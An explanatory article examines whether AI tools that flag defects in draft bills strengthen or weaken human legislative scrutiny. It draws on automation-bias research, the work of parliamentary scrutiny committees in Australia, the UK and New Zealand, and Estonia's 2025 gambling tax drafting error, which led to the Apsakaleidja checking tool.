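# Does AI flagging of defects in bills improve or weaken human legislative scrutiny?

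## What does it mean for software to flag problems in a bill?

A bill is a proposed law that a legislature debates, amends and votes on. Before the vote, people read it for defects. A defect is anything a reviewer would want corrected or questioned, from a wrong cross-reference to an unjustified power. Some legislatures and private citizens now also run bills through language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can analyse a document and answer questions about it. The software returns a list of possible defects, and a person decides what to do about each one.

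The practice is young. Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2024 survey of 115 parliaments and chambers in which only 3% used AI to draft bills or manage amendments, though 27% planned to. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, has encouraged the country's parliament to consider AI checks after a drafting error in gambling tax law that cost the state about €2 million a month, according to Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*

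Such a list could help reviewers find more of a bill's defects, but it could also lead them to deal with the listed problems and stop reading the rest of the bill. There appear to be few direct trials in parliaments, so most of the evidence is about other people who work with automated warnings, such as pilots and doctors.

### From drafting office to vote

Procedures differ between countries, but the United Kingdom's is a useful model. According to the government's guide *Legislative process*, a government bill begins in a department, where policy officials write down what they want to change. The department's lawyers turn this into instructions for the government's specialist drafters, the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel. The instructions set out the current law and the intended new law. At least two drafters usually work on a bill. They send drafts back to the lawyers, who go through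 them with the policy officials, and this continues until both sides think the text achieves the right result as clearly as possible. A Cabinet committee then considers the near-final draft and an assessment of the bill against the European Convention on Human Rights, and decides whether the bill is ready.

Up to this point, nearly everyone who has read the bill works for the government, unless the government has published it in draft. A parliamentary committee may examine a published draft before the bill is formally introduced.

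In Parliament, first reading is a formality. Second reading is a debate on the bill's main principles, and members cannot yet amend the text. At committee stage, members go through the bill line by line, decide whether each clause should stay, and consider amendments. A committee in the House of Commons can also take evidence from outsiders. At report stage, members discuss only amendments, and third reading in the Commons is a last general debate. The other House then goes through most of the same stages, and the text moves between the two until they agree on it. The process can take a few days for an emergency bill or a year for a large one.

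Workman (2010), in *Technical Scrutiny of Bills in New Zealand*, observed that bills there often change considerably as they pass through the House, and argued that amendments need the same checks as the original. A review done when a bill is introduced does not cover clauses that members add months later.

### Technical scrutiny and policy scrutiny

Some legislatures also have a scrutiny committee, which examines bills or regulations against set standards and reports its concerns. Most of these committees do only technical scrutiny, which covers drafting, legality, powers and rights. Workman, who was a clerk in the New Zealand Parliament, distinguished this from scrutiny of the policy itself. A technical reviewer takes the government's aim as given and checks the quality of the legislation meant to achieve it. Policy scrutiny questions whether a measure is wise, fair or workable.

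The Australian Senate's Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills has done technical work of this kind since 1981. It tests every bill against five principles, covering personal rights, loosely defined administrative powers, decisions that nobody can review, the delegation of law-making power, and Parliament's oversight of that power. The committee's *Guidelines* (2022) treat a bill's policy content as context and "not a primary consideration". The UK Parliament divides the work on regulations between two committees. According to the Hansard Society's *What is the aim of parliamentary scrutiny of delegated legislation?*, one mainly considers legal questions, such as whether the drafting is defective, while the other often reports regulations because they raise public policy issues. New Zealand has no specialist committee for bills. Its subject committees do both technical and policy scrutiny,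 but Workman doubted that they did the technical work systematically in every case.

The boundary is less firm than these remits suggest. The Australian principles depend on words such as "unduly" and "inappropriately", and Workman noted that the committee itself has conceded that its terms of reference are "rather vague". When a bill gives officials a new power to search premises, for example, the committee expects the explanatory memorandum (the government's commentary on the bill) to justify that power and describe the safeguards. The committee may therefore accept wording in one bill and query identical wording in another, and a tool that analyses only the clauses lacks some of the information it needs to tell the two apart.

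### Seven kinds of defect

Suppose a government introduces a Boarding Kennels Bill that requires anyone who boards dogs for money to have a licence from the local council. Each of the invented clauses below contains one defect.

| Kind of defect | Invented clause | Why a reviewer would object |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cross-reference | "A person who holds a licence under section 4 must display it at the entrance." | Section 4 sets fees. Councils grant licences under section 5. |
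| Contradiction with existing law | "The council must destroy inspection records after two years." | An Act already in force requires councils to keep such records for six years. |
| Vague term | "The council may refuse a licence to an unsuitable person." | The bill gives no test of suitability, so two councils could treat the same applicant differently. |
| Over-wide delegated power | "The minister may by regulations amend any Act for purposes connected with animals." | The minister could rewrite laws that have nothing to do with kennels, without a new bill. |
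| Rights problem | "An inspector may enter any home at any time to look for dogs." | The inspector needs neither a warrant nor any ground for suspicion. |
| Missing provision | "The council may revoke a licence by written notice." | Nothing in the bill lets the owner appeal. |
| Bad policy effect | "Every kennel must pay an annual fee of £2,000." | Small kennels may close or carry on without a licence. |

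A missing provision is a defect of omission. The revocation clause is sound in itself, but no later clause follows it up.

Real bills have defects like these. New Zealand's Legislation Design and Advisory Committee, a group of officials and outside lawyers, advised on 28 bills before their introduction in 2022. Its *Annual Report* (2023) lists recurring problems, including conflicts with existing legislation, significant policy left to regulations, and provisions that did not serve the bill's stated aim. The committee's chair, Mark Steel, wrote that pressure to produce policy and legislation quickly contributed to all the trends in the report.

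The seven defects differ in what a reader needs to find them. A reader needs only the bill to see that section 4 is about fees, but needs the other Act as well to see the clash over records. Noticing the missing appeal requires thinking about what a fair licensing scheme would contain and then checking that this one lacks it. Knowing how much a small kennel earns helps a reader see what is wrong with the fee.

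### Flags, false alarms and misses

A flag is a passage or issue that a tool marks as a possible defect for a person to judge. Bill-checking software is similar in this respect to spell-checkers and collision warnings. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) class such tools as alerting systems. The user can also see the underlying material and decides whether the flagged problem is real.

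There are four possible outcomes. If the tool marks the reference to section 4, that is a true flag. If it marks the word "kennel" as undefined, that is a false alarm, because section 1 defines the word. Failing to flag the missing appeal is a miss, and leaving a sound clause unmarked is a correct silence. A user looking at an unmarked clause cannot tell a miss from a correct silence.

The catch rate is the share of real defects that a reviewer, a tool or the two together find. If a bill has 20 defects and a tool produces 25 flags, 10 of them correct, the tool has a catch rate of 50%, with 15 false alarms and 10 misses. A developer can usually raise a tool's catch rate by making it flag more readily, but this also tends to produce more false alarms, as Alberdi and colleagues point out, and each one takes time to dismiss.

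Software can miss problems in a bill for several reasons. Palmirani, Bresciani and colleagues (2024) warned in *Report on AI in Parliamentary Context* that some algorithms treat "art. 3" and "art. 13" as similar because the words are similar, although the articles may have nothing in common. They also argued that a model needs information about which laws are still in force and about the texts a clause cites.

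This counting assumes that someone can say what the real defects are. That is easy for a cross-reference but not for the £2,000 fee, because a member who wants fewer kennels will call the flag a false alarm, while one with kennel owners in the constituency will call it the most useful item on the list. Catch rates are therefore most meaningful in technical scrutiny.

### Automation bias and its two errors

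Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching and checking for oneself. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues described it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, reproduces their definition. Linda Skitka, who worked with Mosier on simulated flight tasks, distinguished two errors that can result. Her definitions in *Automation*, a report to NASA, apply to legislative work with little change.

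A person makes a commission error when they accept a flag or recommendation that is wrong. Suppose the tool reports that the kennels bill conflicts with an animal welfare Act, although Parliament removed the conflict when it amended the Act last year. A committee lawyer copies the point into a draft report without opening the Act.

An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the tool did not flag it. Suppose the list for the kennels bill has eleven items and none concerns appeals. A member works through all eleven and stops there, but on an unaided reading (one done without seeing the tool's flags) would have asked what happens to an owner who loses a licence. People also overlook missing appeal provisions without any software, so the miss is an omission error only if the missing flag caused it. Establishing that requires comparing aided and unaided readings.

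Laziness is only one possible reason that readers miss problems the software did not flag. Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency", the usual explanation, and describe other causes. False alarms can use up the time a reader needed for the rest of the document. A reader may also unintentionally demand stronger grounds for questioning unmarked text, and so accept a borderline clause they would once have queried.

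The concepts apply to committees better than the error rates do. In Skitka's first experiment, students sat alone at a screen and had ten seconds to respond to a gauge. A committee has several members, legal staff and days or weeks. The Australian Senate committee also usually writes to the responsible minister about a concern, and the minister has good reason to point out any mistake in it. This gives some protection against commission errors but much less against omission errors, because the committee can't ask about a defect it hasn't noticed.

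### Two expectations

Supporters of flagging point to the shortage of expert time. The office that drafts legislation for the US House of Representatives prepared 30,494 bills in the 2023–24 Congress. It has 78 attorneys, 58% of them with less than ten years' service, and drafts written with AI are adding to their workload, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. Those attorneys are drafters, but the staff who scrutinise bills face the same shortage of time. Bar-Siman-Tov summarises an argument by Michał Araszkiewicz and Monika Florczak-Wątor that AI tools, including software that detects errors in drafts, can significantly reduce inconsistencies, ambiguities and structural faults. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, suggests in *The role of AI in parliaments* that software could compare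 a draft with existing law to help avoid conflicts. On this view, software does the tedious comparison and catches errors that tired readers miss, leaving people more time for questions of judgement.

The contrary expectation is that legislators will check only the flagged problems instead of reviewing the whole bill. The IPU's *Generic risks and biases* warns that users who do not understand AI may become "overly reliant on flawed AI systems", and the IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* advises extreme caution about AI in core legislative systems. Scarce time strengthens this worry, because a member with one hour, a 200-page bill and 25 flags will probably spend the hour on the flags.

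Few people in this debate want software to make the decisions. Roberta Metsola, president of the European Parliament, accepts that AI can help draft amendments but insists that members stay personally responsible for every legislative decision, according to Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*. Personal responsibility does not settle whether flagging improves scrutiny, because a member can rule on every flag and never read an unflagged clause. Flagging could also improve scrutiny in some ways and weaken it in others. In a simulation with 120 medical students, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct computer advice reduced the number of prescribing errors they missed and incorrect advice increased it. Prescriptions are much shorter than bills, but a single list of flags could have both effects.

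How often a committee acts on the software's flags would not reveal much. In 2007 New Zealand's expert advisers on legislation made submissions on ten bills, and committees adopted the proposed changes in eight, by Workman's count. That could mean the advice was good, the committees deferred to it, or both.

A better measure is how many of the unflagged defects people find with and without the list. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 12 of the 20 defects in the earlier example. The tool flags 10 of the 20, and the reviewer confirms them all. If the reviewer then reads the rest as carefully as before, and the other 10 defects are no harder than average to find, the reviewer should find 6 of them, for a total of 16. If the reviewer skims and finds only 1, the total is 11, which is worse than with no software, even though the reviewer handled every flag correctly. Researchers need to know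 where the unflagged defects are to make this comparison, so they usually place known errors, called seeded defects, in a test copy of the text.

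## How do scrutiny committees find defects without AI?

A scrutiny committee's lawyers and researchers first check each text against a fixed set of grounds and draft comments. Members then meet, usually every week that their parliament sits, and agree a report. Because members already work from lists their staff produce, a list of flags from software should be compared with those lists.

### Four committees and their grounds

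The Australian Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills applies its five principles to every bill. In 2023 it had six senators from three parties, a secretariat of ten and an outside legal adviser, Professor Leighton McDonald. According to its *Annual report 2023* (2024), the committee considered 212 bills that year and commented on 105. About half of its comments concerned personal rights and liberties. Among these, it objected most often to clauses that reverse the evidential burden of proof, requiring an accused person to produce evidence on a point the prosecution would normally have to address. Heavy penalties and privacy came next. In 2021 and 2022 the committee had objected most often to the delegation of law-making power.

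The committee also checks amendments, which partly addresses Workman's concern about text that members add after a bill is introduced. In 2023 it considered 68 amendments and commented on 22.

The UK's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments has seven members from each House. It examines statutory instruments, which are mostly rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. It can draw Parliament's attention to an instrument on nine grounds. Eight are specific, such as defective drafting, doubt about whether the minister had the power to make the rule, and backdated effect that the Act did not authorise. The ninth covers anything else except the merits of the policy.

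The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments examined 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 session and reported 138, according to its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* (April 2026). It cited failure to follow proper legislative practice 52 times, defective drafting 49 times, a need for explanation 26 times and doubt about legal power 21 times. Eighteen of the 138 instruments needed only an explanation, which the committee does not necessarily regard as a criticism. Results varied widely between departments. The committee reported 19 of the Ministry of Justice's 95 instruments but only 4 of the Treasury's 140.

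The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee considers whether bills give ministers too much law-making power. For each bill, the government sends it a memorandum that lists the powers and gives reasons for them. The committee recently criticised the Commercial Payments Bill, which sets general rules on when businesses must pay each other but lets the Secretary of State exclude types of contract. According to Financial Institutions News (2026), a trade publication, the committee objected that wider exceptions would weaken the general rules. The committee is concerned with how much such a power leaves for a minister to decide later, even if its drafting is clear. It had reached its 47th report by February 2026, according to Bill Papers' *Select Committee report*, an online list of papers relevant to bills.

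New Zealand's Regulations Review Committee works mainly on regulations already in force. Parliament's standing orders give it nine grounds for raising concerns about a regulation, including that it trespasses unduly on personal rights, makes an unexpected use of the minister's powers, or contains material that belongs in an Act. The committee can also ask Parliament to strike out a regulation (RNZ, 2025). The New Zealand Centre for Public Law publishes a digest of the committee's work, the seventh edition of which covers reports up to the end of 2019.

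Two other Australian committees publish comparable figures. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights checks bills and regulations against the country's international obligations, and a Senate committee examines delegated legislation. The Parliament of Australia's *Procedure Office* describes the work of both committees' staff in 2023–24.

| Committee and period | Texts examined | Texts commented on or reported | Share |
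|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Senate, Scrutiny of Bills, 2023 | 212 bills | 105 | 50% |
| Australian Parliament, Human Rights, 2023–24 | 199 bills | 42 | 21% |
| Australian Senate, Delegated Legislation, 2023–24 | 1,550 instruments | 196 | 13% |
| UK Parliament, Statutory Instruments, 2024–26 | 1,324 instruments | 138 | 10% |

These shares are weak evidence of which committee is the most thorough. The committees apply different standards, and a lawyer has much less to query in a routine order that brings part of an Act into force than in a bill that creates new offences. The committees also count different things. The UK committee's total of 138 excludes small and obvious errors, which its lawyers settle by writing to the department.

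The published figures do not include the defects that a committee missed, so none of the shares is a catch rate either. Researchers therefore have no human baseline for comparing software with existing scrutiny.

### Who reads first

The clearest figures on how much of the reading staff do come from Australia. In 2023–24 the Scrutiny of Bills secretariat examined 207 bills and drafted 18 reports, with comments on 83 bills. The human rights secretariat examined 199 bills and 1,619 legislative instruments, and drafted comments on 42 of the bills and 30 of the instruments. According to the Parliament of Australia, the secretariats prepare reports "for the consideration of the committees" and then finalise them for publication. Staff have therefore identified which bills raise concerns before the senators meet.

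The Senate's small Procedure Office does this work. It had the equivalent of 23.2 full-time staff in 2023–24, and a later Parliament of Australia paper on its resources gives a figure of 22.5 for 2024–25. Those totals include the three scrutiny secretariats and the people who draft amendments for senators, train their staff and organise public lectures.

In the UK, lawyers known as counsel advise the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, and they do some of their checking before Parliament formally receives the text. Many important instruments need a vote in Parliament and arrive first as drafts. Departments routinely send these drafts to counsel beforehand, so the departments can correct problems in private. Most other instruments become law as soon as the minister signs them, so counsel usually see them only afterwards.

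Staff screening is common elsewhere too. COSAC (2026), the conference of parliamentary committees on European Union affairs, asked parliaments and chambers how they analyse proposed EU laws. Of 36 respondents, 16 had a dedicated team of in-house experts and 13 relied on committee secretariats or legal services, though respondents could choose more than one answer. When a proposal was complex or strategically important, 29 asked their government or its representatives in Brussels for explanatory material, and 21 consulted outside experts.

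An adviser's draft, like a list of AI flags, directs members to some clauses and away from others. Members who discuss only the draft can't discover what the adviser overlooked. They can therefore make an omission error without any software, although people would usually call it misplaced trust in staff.

The adviser has read the bill with the committee's principles in mind, so a senator can ask why a particular clause raised no concern. The adviser might answer that the explanatory memorandum justified it, or admit to having missed it. But when an AI tool leaves a clause unmarked, it is possible that nobody has considered it.

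The adviser's reading matters most on these committees because the adviser reads every clause of a bill, while many members probably never do. Much of the worry about flagging, however, concerns legislators who skip the unflagged parts. If the adviser sees a tool's flags before reading the bill for the first time, any automation bias would affect the one stage at which somebody is meant to read the whole text. Giving the flags only to members would leave the adviser's reading intact.

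### Do members change what their advisers propose?

Nobody appears to have measured how much committee members change the drafts their staff write. That would require comparing the drafts with the reports that members agreed, and committees do not normally publish the drafts. Official performance measures do not cover this either. The Australian Senate's department assesses whether the secretariats' advice was accurate, on time and satisfactory to the committees, but members who accept every draft without reading it closely would also report that they were satisfied.

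In 2023–24 the delegated legislation secretariat identified 243 instruments that might raise concerns, and 196 for the attention of the Senate. The previous year's figures were 271 and 115. The gap between the two figures does not show how many instruments members dropped, because a concern can also disappear when a minister gives a good explanation or promises to amend the instrument. The department does not break the numbers down, or state that every instrument in the smaller group also belonged to the larger one. The ratio of the second figure to the first nearly doubled between the two years, and the reason is not known.

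There is better evidence that members agree with each other. The Scottish Parliament's *Legacy report of the Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee, Session 6* (2026) records that members unanimously agreed every report on the subordinate legislation they considered at weekly meetings that session. The committee links this to its technical and legal focus, and believes agreement makes its scrutiny stronger. New Zealand's committee also tries to stop government members from refusing to find fault and opposition members from objecting to everything. Even so, it sometimes makes a majority finding and records the minority's views, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Regulations Review Committee*.

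Unanimity does not show how much attention members paid. Members from rival parties may have argued over each point until they could all accept the wording, or they may have treated the lawyers' draft as politically neutral and approved it in minutes.

### What happens after a committee raises a concern

Once a minister has answered the Australian committee's letter, the committee publishes its response. Three bills from 2023 show how differently this can end.

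The first was a bill on medicines and medical devices. An existing law allowed the head of the health department to release information about these products, such as complaints or suspected tampering. The bill removed any duty to hear from affected people beforehand. According to the explanatory memorandum, officials might need to release safety information urgently. The committee replied that this did not justify so broad an exclusion, because some of the information would not be urgent. For example, if tampering was possible, it might sometimes be better to ask the manufacturer first.

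The minister defended the broad version and told the committee that the government could not identify narrower wording that would be both safe and workable. The committee left the question to the Senate. On 9 March 2023 both Houses agreed to government amendments that confined the exclusion to releases in the interests of public health or safety and to information about the safety of a product. The amendments partly met the committee's request to confine the exclusion to urgent cases.

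The second was a counter-terrorism bill that made it an offence to access violent extremist material online. The committee asked whether people could commit the offence by accident, for example if the material appeared in a social media feed. After a second letter, the Attorney-General explained that a person would have to be reckless, meaning aware of a substantial risk that the material was of this kind. The government kept the offence but clarified the explanatory memorandum by adding the definition of "access". The answer was largely reassuring, and two rounds of letters settled the matter, which suggests that an unfounded concern need not do much harm if the minister has time to answer.

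In the third case, the House of Representatives received a bill on visa conditions on 16 November 2023 and it passed the same day, leaving the committee no time to comment. A second bill, which amended the new law, arrived on 27 November, and the committee published serious concerns about it two days later. Parliament passed that bill on 6 December, and the committee was still waiting for the minister's reply when it wrote its annual report.

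Ministers often reply late. The committee asked for 87 responses in 2023, and 33 came late. Since 2016 the late share has ranged from 19% to 62%. A tool that produced comments faster would not make ministers reply sooner, but it might have given the senators some comments to read on 16 November.

Under a Commons standing order, the UK committee must give the department a chance to explain an instrument before publishing a criticism of it. The committee then prints the department's memorandum with its report. Like the Australian committee's letters, this exchange guards mainly against commission errors.

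### How much influence do committees have?

Amendments are the most visible sign of a committee's influence and the easiest to count. The Australian committee gives four examples of bills that Parliament amended in 2023 in ways that addressed the committee's concerns. The committee may not have caused these changes, since other committees, interest groups and opposition parties often object to the same clause, and a government may have been planning the change anyway. The medicines bill is a relatively strong case because the minister first refused a narrower wording and then accepted one, but that sequence alone does not show whose objection led to the change.

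Simple counts can also understate Parliament's influence. Meg Russell and Daniel Gover, in *Legislation at Westminster* (2017), followed 12 government bills through the UK Parliament, examined more than 4,000 amendments and interviewed over 100 people. Ministers proposed nearly all the amendments that succeeded, but when the researchers traced the origins of these changes, they found that many of the substantial ones responded to pressure from members of either House. They also argued that ministers adjust their plans in advance to avoid trouble in Parliament. They studied Parliament as a whole, so their results do not give a figure for any one scrutiny committee.

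Committees make the same argument about themselves. The Australian committee claims an "unseen influence" on bills before their introduction, though it accepts that this is difficult to quantify. The House of Lords Constitution Committee (2018) credits the Delegated Powers committee with persuading the government to amend powers in bills and with making ministers and their officials think harder during drafting. A sceptic could reply that nobody can disprove an influence that leaves no evidence. Careful drafters might avoid a badly justified search power even without a committee, if only because they expect a challenge in court.

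Some of this influence is documented, however. The Australian government's drafting office instructs its staff to warn departments about provisions likely to interest the committee, and to read the committee's published comments on bills they have drafted. In December 2023 the head of the office told the committee that the office had reissued one of its directions after discussions with the committee. Drafters must now refer certain clauses that protect people from legal liability to the Attorney-General's Department. This is evidence that procedure changed, but not of how many clauses were drafted differently as a result.

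The UK figures give a stronger hint that counsel's early comments lead departments to fix their drafts. Of the 138 instruments that the Joint Committee reported in 2024–26, only one was a draft of the kind that departments routinely send to counsel in advance. This is not proof, because the committee does not say how many of the 1,324 instruments were drafts of this kind, and departments may take more trouble over texts that need a vote. But the number of published criticisms is a poor measure of a committee's value, because every error that counsel catches early reduces that number.

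The same problem would affect a parliament that introduced AI flagging. If a committee reported fewer defects in the following year, nobody could tell from the total alone whether drafters had used the tool first and corrected their mistakes or the committee's staff had started to overlook more.

### Checklists and stock explanations

A fixed set of grounds makes scrutiny more consistent, but officials can learn to satisfy it on paper. Critics worry that officials will paste the same standard explanations into one bill after another. In the UK, for example, a minister who introduces a government bill must normally declare that, in their view, it is compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The declaration is a single sentence, almost identical on every bill, and gives the minister's conclusion without the reasons for it.

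Australia goes further by requiring public servants to draft a statement of compatibility for new legislation, which sets out the government's view of its effect on human rights. The human rights committee then assesses those claims independently, as the Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal organisation, explains. This is meant to make officials think about rights while they can still change the policy, but it could also lead them to settle the policy first and find suitable wording afterwards.

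Which of these happens depends partly on whether anyone tests the explanation against the clause. The medicines bill came with a specific and plausible explanation, and a reader using a checklist could have recorded that reasons were given. The committee noticed that the explanation covered only urgent releases, while the clause covered all releases. To find that mismatch, it had to compare the two texts and think about situations that neither mentioned.

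The evidence that standards improve drafting over time is mixed. The Australian committee commented on 40% of the bills it considered in 2019, 48% in 2020 and 2021, 44% in 2022 and 50% in 2023. Governments have had the committee's principles since 1981, so the share might be expected to fall if departments were steadily learning from them. But the mix of bills changes each year, and a few bills can distort the figures. The committee attributes the 2023 increase in its comments about rights to a small number of bills that each raised several concerns. The figures also do not show how much worse the bills would have been without the committee.

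British committees have also seen problems recur. In 2018 the Constitution Committee urged the government to accept the Delegated Powers committee's recommendations more often and to apply the lessons to future bills, which suggests that ministers were not doing so reliably. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments now publishes its totals by department, hoping to reduce repeated mistakes. In a June 2026 letter, printed in the follow-up to the committee's *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, the government replied that departments had revised their internal processes, updated their training or involved more senior people, but it gave no figures on whether errors had fallen.

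Checklists may also narrow what reviewers look for. The Australian committee says it stays alert to new kinds of problem, but only 6% of the issues it raised about rights and liberties in 2023 fell outside its named categories. That may be because the categories, after four decades of use, cover most problems, or because staff find it easier to recognise a familiar problem than to describe an unfamiliar one. The UK committee's results are evidence against this narrowing, because its most frequent complaint, failure to follow proper legislative practice, is not among its eight specific grounds. The committee can raise it under the ninth ground, which is open-ended.

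But a list of standard questions can help people notice what a bill lacks. In January 2026 Senator Dean Smith, chair of the Australian committee, announced a unanimous report on a bill that raised concerns about freedom of expression and ministerial powers. One concern was that the bill had no sunset clause to end its powers automatically after a set period. A reader who expects a sunset clause will look for one, just as a reader who applies the committee's principle on unreviewable decisions to the kennels bill will look for an appeal.

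## Which legislatures use AI to check bills, and how do the tools work?

Few legislatures appear to use AI to check bills for defects. The best-documented tool for the job, Estonia's Apsakaleidja ("slip-up finder"), does not belong to a parliament. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, built it in one day, after a drafting error had exempted the country's online casinos from tax.

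### One extra word

Estonia taxes what online gambling companies keep from bets after paying out prizes. In the *Gambling Tax Act* (2009) of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, one clause covers remote games of chance and remote games of skill together, and a later section sets the rate for that clause. In 2025 the governing coalition wanted to cut the rate from 6% to 4% in yearly steps. Parliament passed the cut on 3 December, in a longer Act that also changed gambling licences, penalties and arts funding.

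That Act, the Riigikogu's *Hasartmänguseaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2025), contains a separate line for each step.

| In force from | Rate | What the rate applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 5.5% | the *skill-game* amount in the clause on remote gambling |
| 1 January 2027 | 5% | the amount in that clause |
| 1 January 2028 | 4.5% | the amount in that clause |
| 1 January 2029 | 4% | the amount in that clause |

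The line for 2026 has one extra word, *osavusmängu* ("skill game"). Online games of chance were still listed as taxable but no longer had a tax rate.

Ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff, committee members and the President's office all had the chance to notice the error, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*, modparl's interview with Ilves. But the bill came from members of parliament, and the finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, said it had not gone through the normal rounds of approval, according to ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*. Ligi blamed the legislators, while Tanel Tein, a leading MP on the bill, blamed ministry officials. Tein said a ministry comment introduced the word in September, a correction removed it in November, and the version for second reading included it again.

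The Finance Committee's list of amendments for that reading, the Riigikogu's *Muudatusettepanekute loetelu* (2025), contains 32 numbered items, none of which would change the part of the bill with the faulty line. A member who prepared for the debate by reading only the proposed changes would not have seen the word. Critics see much the same danger in a list of AI flags.

The list also shows that the committee dropped provisions on suspending licences, age limits for online lotteries and identity checks, saying each time that the bill was too urgent for proper analysis.

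SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* reports that Aivar Kokk, an MP from outside the coalition, found the error in January and told the public broadcaster. Apsakaleidja did not exist yet. A lawyer for a gambling company said everyone understood the exemption to be a clerical error, but parliament still had to change the text. On 10 February the Riigikogu passed the *Hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seadus* (2026), which deleted the single word and took effect on 1 March. SBC News (2026) reported that the change was not retrospective and that the government did not pursue the tax for January and February.

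The fault was an extra word in a bill meant to cut the tax, but some accounts misreport it. For example, modparl describes a missing word in a bill meant to raise the tax.

The published costs differ but mostly seem to cover different periods. modparl gives €2 million a month. SBC News' *Estonia iGaming hub plans hit roadblock as long-serving adviser dismissed* (2026) gives about €4 million, which fits two months at that rate. The figure in the headline of AInauten's *The $28 Million Mistake That Inspired Estonia's AI 'Fuckup Finder'* is close to a full year's loss at €2 million a month. If nobody had noticed the mistake, the losses would have continued for that full year, until the correct line for 2027 replaced the faulty one.

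The tax cut may cost more than the drafting error did. The Finance Ministry had warned that, if no new gambling companies came to Estonia, the cut could reduce receipts by about €6 million in 2026, rising to €13 million in 2029. The estimates total €37 million over four years. In June 2026 the ministry confirmed that no new online casino had entered the market, though two applications were pending, according to SBC News' *Estonia PM calls on review of iGaming tax reduction* (2026). The prime minister has since asked for an early review. Some members of the largest governing party had questioned the projections before the vote. Deleting the extra word in time would not have settled this dispute, which was a matter for policy scrutiny.

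### Ilves's test and the tool he built

Ilves learned of the error from the news and wanted to know whether AI would have caught it. He gave the existing law and the new amendment to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and asked whether there were inconsistencies. He told modparl that both found the problem immediately.

Ilves had an easier task than the committee's staff. He already knew that the amendment contained a serious error, chose the two relevant texts, and asked about the right kind of defect. A lawyer reading the bill in November also had about 50 changes to the Gambling Act to review, and no particular reason to suspect a line about tax rates.

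Ilves's account also leaves out how many other passages the models flagged. Any reader would have dealt with the extra word if it was one of two flags, but a tired reader could have passed over it among forty. The test is good evidence that models could recognise this defect when someone pointed them towards it, but it does not show what share of defects they would catch.

Lack of access to AI was probably not the obstacle. By April 2025 the Estonian parliament was giving members and staff guidance and training in popular AI tools, according to the IPU's *The Estonian Parliament trains MPs and staff in using AI tools* (2025). Ilves supposed that either nobody had thought to check this bill with AI or somebody had tried with the wrong instructions.

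The parliament publishes its draft bills as open data that software can collect automatically. Ilves, who is not a programmer or a lawyer, described the tool he wanted to Lovable, a service that writes software from such descriptions, and had a working prototype within minutes. He spent another three or four hours that day adjusting it. The hardest part was collecting the full text of long bills before the parliament's server cut the connection. He published the tool at seven the next morning, and the prime minister shared it within two hours.

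Apsakaleidja analyses every draft bill submitted to the parliament. It looks for inconsistencies, missing references, ambiguous wording and unintended legal consequences, and produces a report with a risk rating for each possible problem.

Officials told Ilves that they had already used the tool to find and correct new errors in bills they were working on. This account is encouraging but second-hand, and Ilves named no bills and gave no numbers. Nobody appears to have published a count of the tool's correct flags, false alarms and misses. AInauten, a news digest, concluded that its accuracy in real use was still unproven.

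Ilves called the tool a rough beta and acknowledged its weaknesses. The most serious is that it reads only the draft bill, not the laws the bill would change, so it lacks one of the two texts he had given Claude and Gemini. It might still have caught the gambling error, because the 2026 line differs from three almost identical lines in the same bill, but confirming this would require testing the tool on the version members had in November.

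Since October 2026 Ilves has had an official role on the Eesti.ai council, where he is responsible for AI adoption in the public sector, according to Деловые ведомости's *Лукас Ильвес возглавит внедрение ИИ в государственном секторе Эстонии* (2026). That may make an official successor to Apsakaleidja more likely, though his role covers the whole public sector and not bills in particular.

### From a bill to a list of flags

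A more complete checker would obtain the bill, retrieve the laws it amends, ask a model about each kind of defect, rate the results, and present them to a reader. It can lose information at every step, and the gambling bill contains good examples.

**Obtaining the bill.** If the connection fails halfway through a long document, the model may receive only the first part and report no defects in the rest. Small formatting errors can also change the meaning. Estonian drafters number an inserted section with a raised figure, so a new section between 10 and 11 becomes section 10¹. The December Act inserts a section 10¹ about audits and, much further down, repeals subsections 2 and 4 of section 101. If software flattens the raised figure, section 10¹ also becomes "section 101", and a model could falsely report that the bill creates two rules and immediately repeals them.

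Staff also have to run the software again whenever a bill's text changes, including when they combine agreed amendments into a new version. If Tein's account is correct, the extra word was absent from one text in November and present in the next. A check of the corrected text would have found nothing, and an official who remembered that result might have seen no reason to run another.

The faulty line amends the Gambling Tax Act indirectly, by rewriting part of a 2023 amending Act that changes the tax rates. To work out the line's effect, software has to retrieve the existing law, following the line to the 2023 Act, then to the section on rates, and then to the clause that lists what the rate applies to. It also needs the Gambling Act, because the tax Act relies on that Act's definition of "game of skill".

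A simple search for the law in force could break this chain, because it might leave out amendments that parliament has passed but that have not yet taken effect. Ilves raised a related difficulty when he told modparl that draft bills do not correspond one-to-one with existing laws; the December Act, for example, changes four.

Once the software has the right texts, it can apply the amendments and give the model the law as it would read afterwards. This would have made the gambling error much easier to see, because the amended law would have listed two kinds of taxed games but included a 2026 rate for only one.

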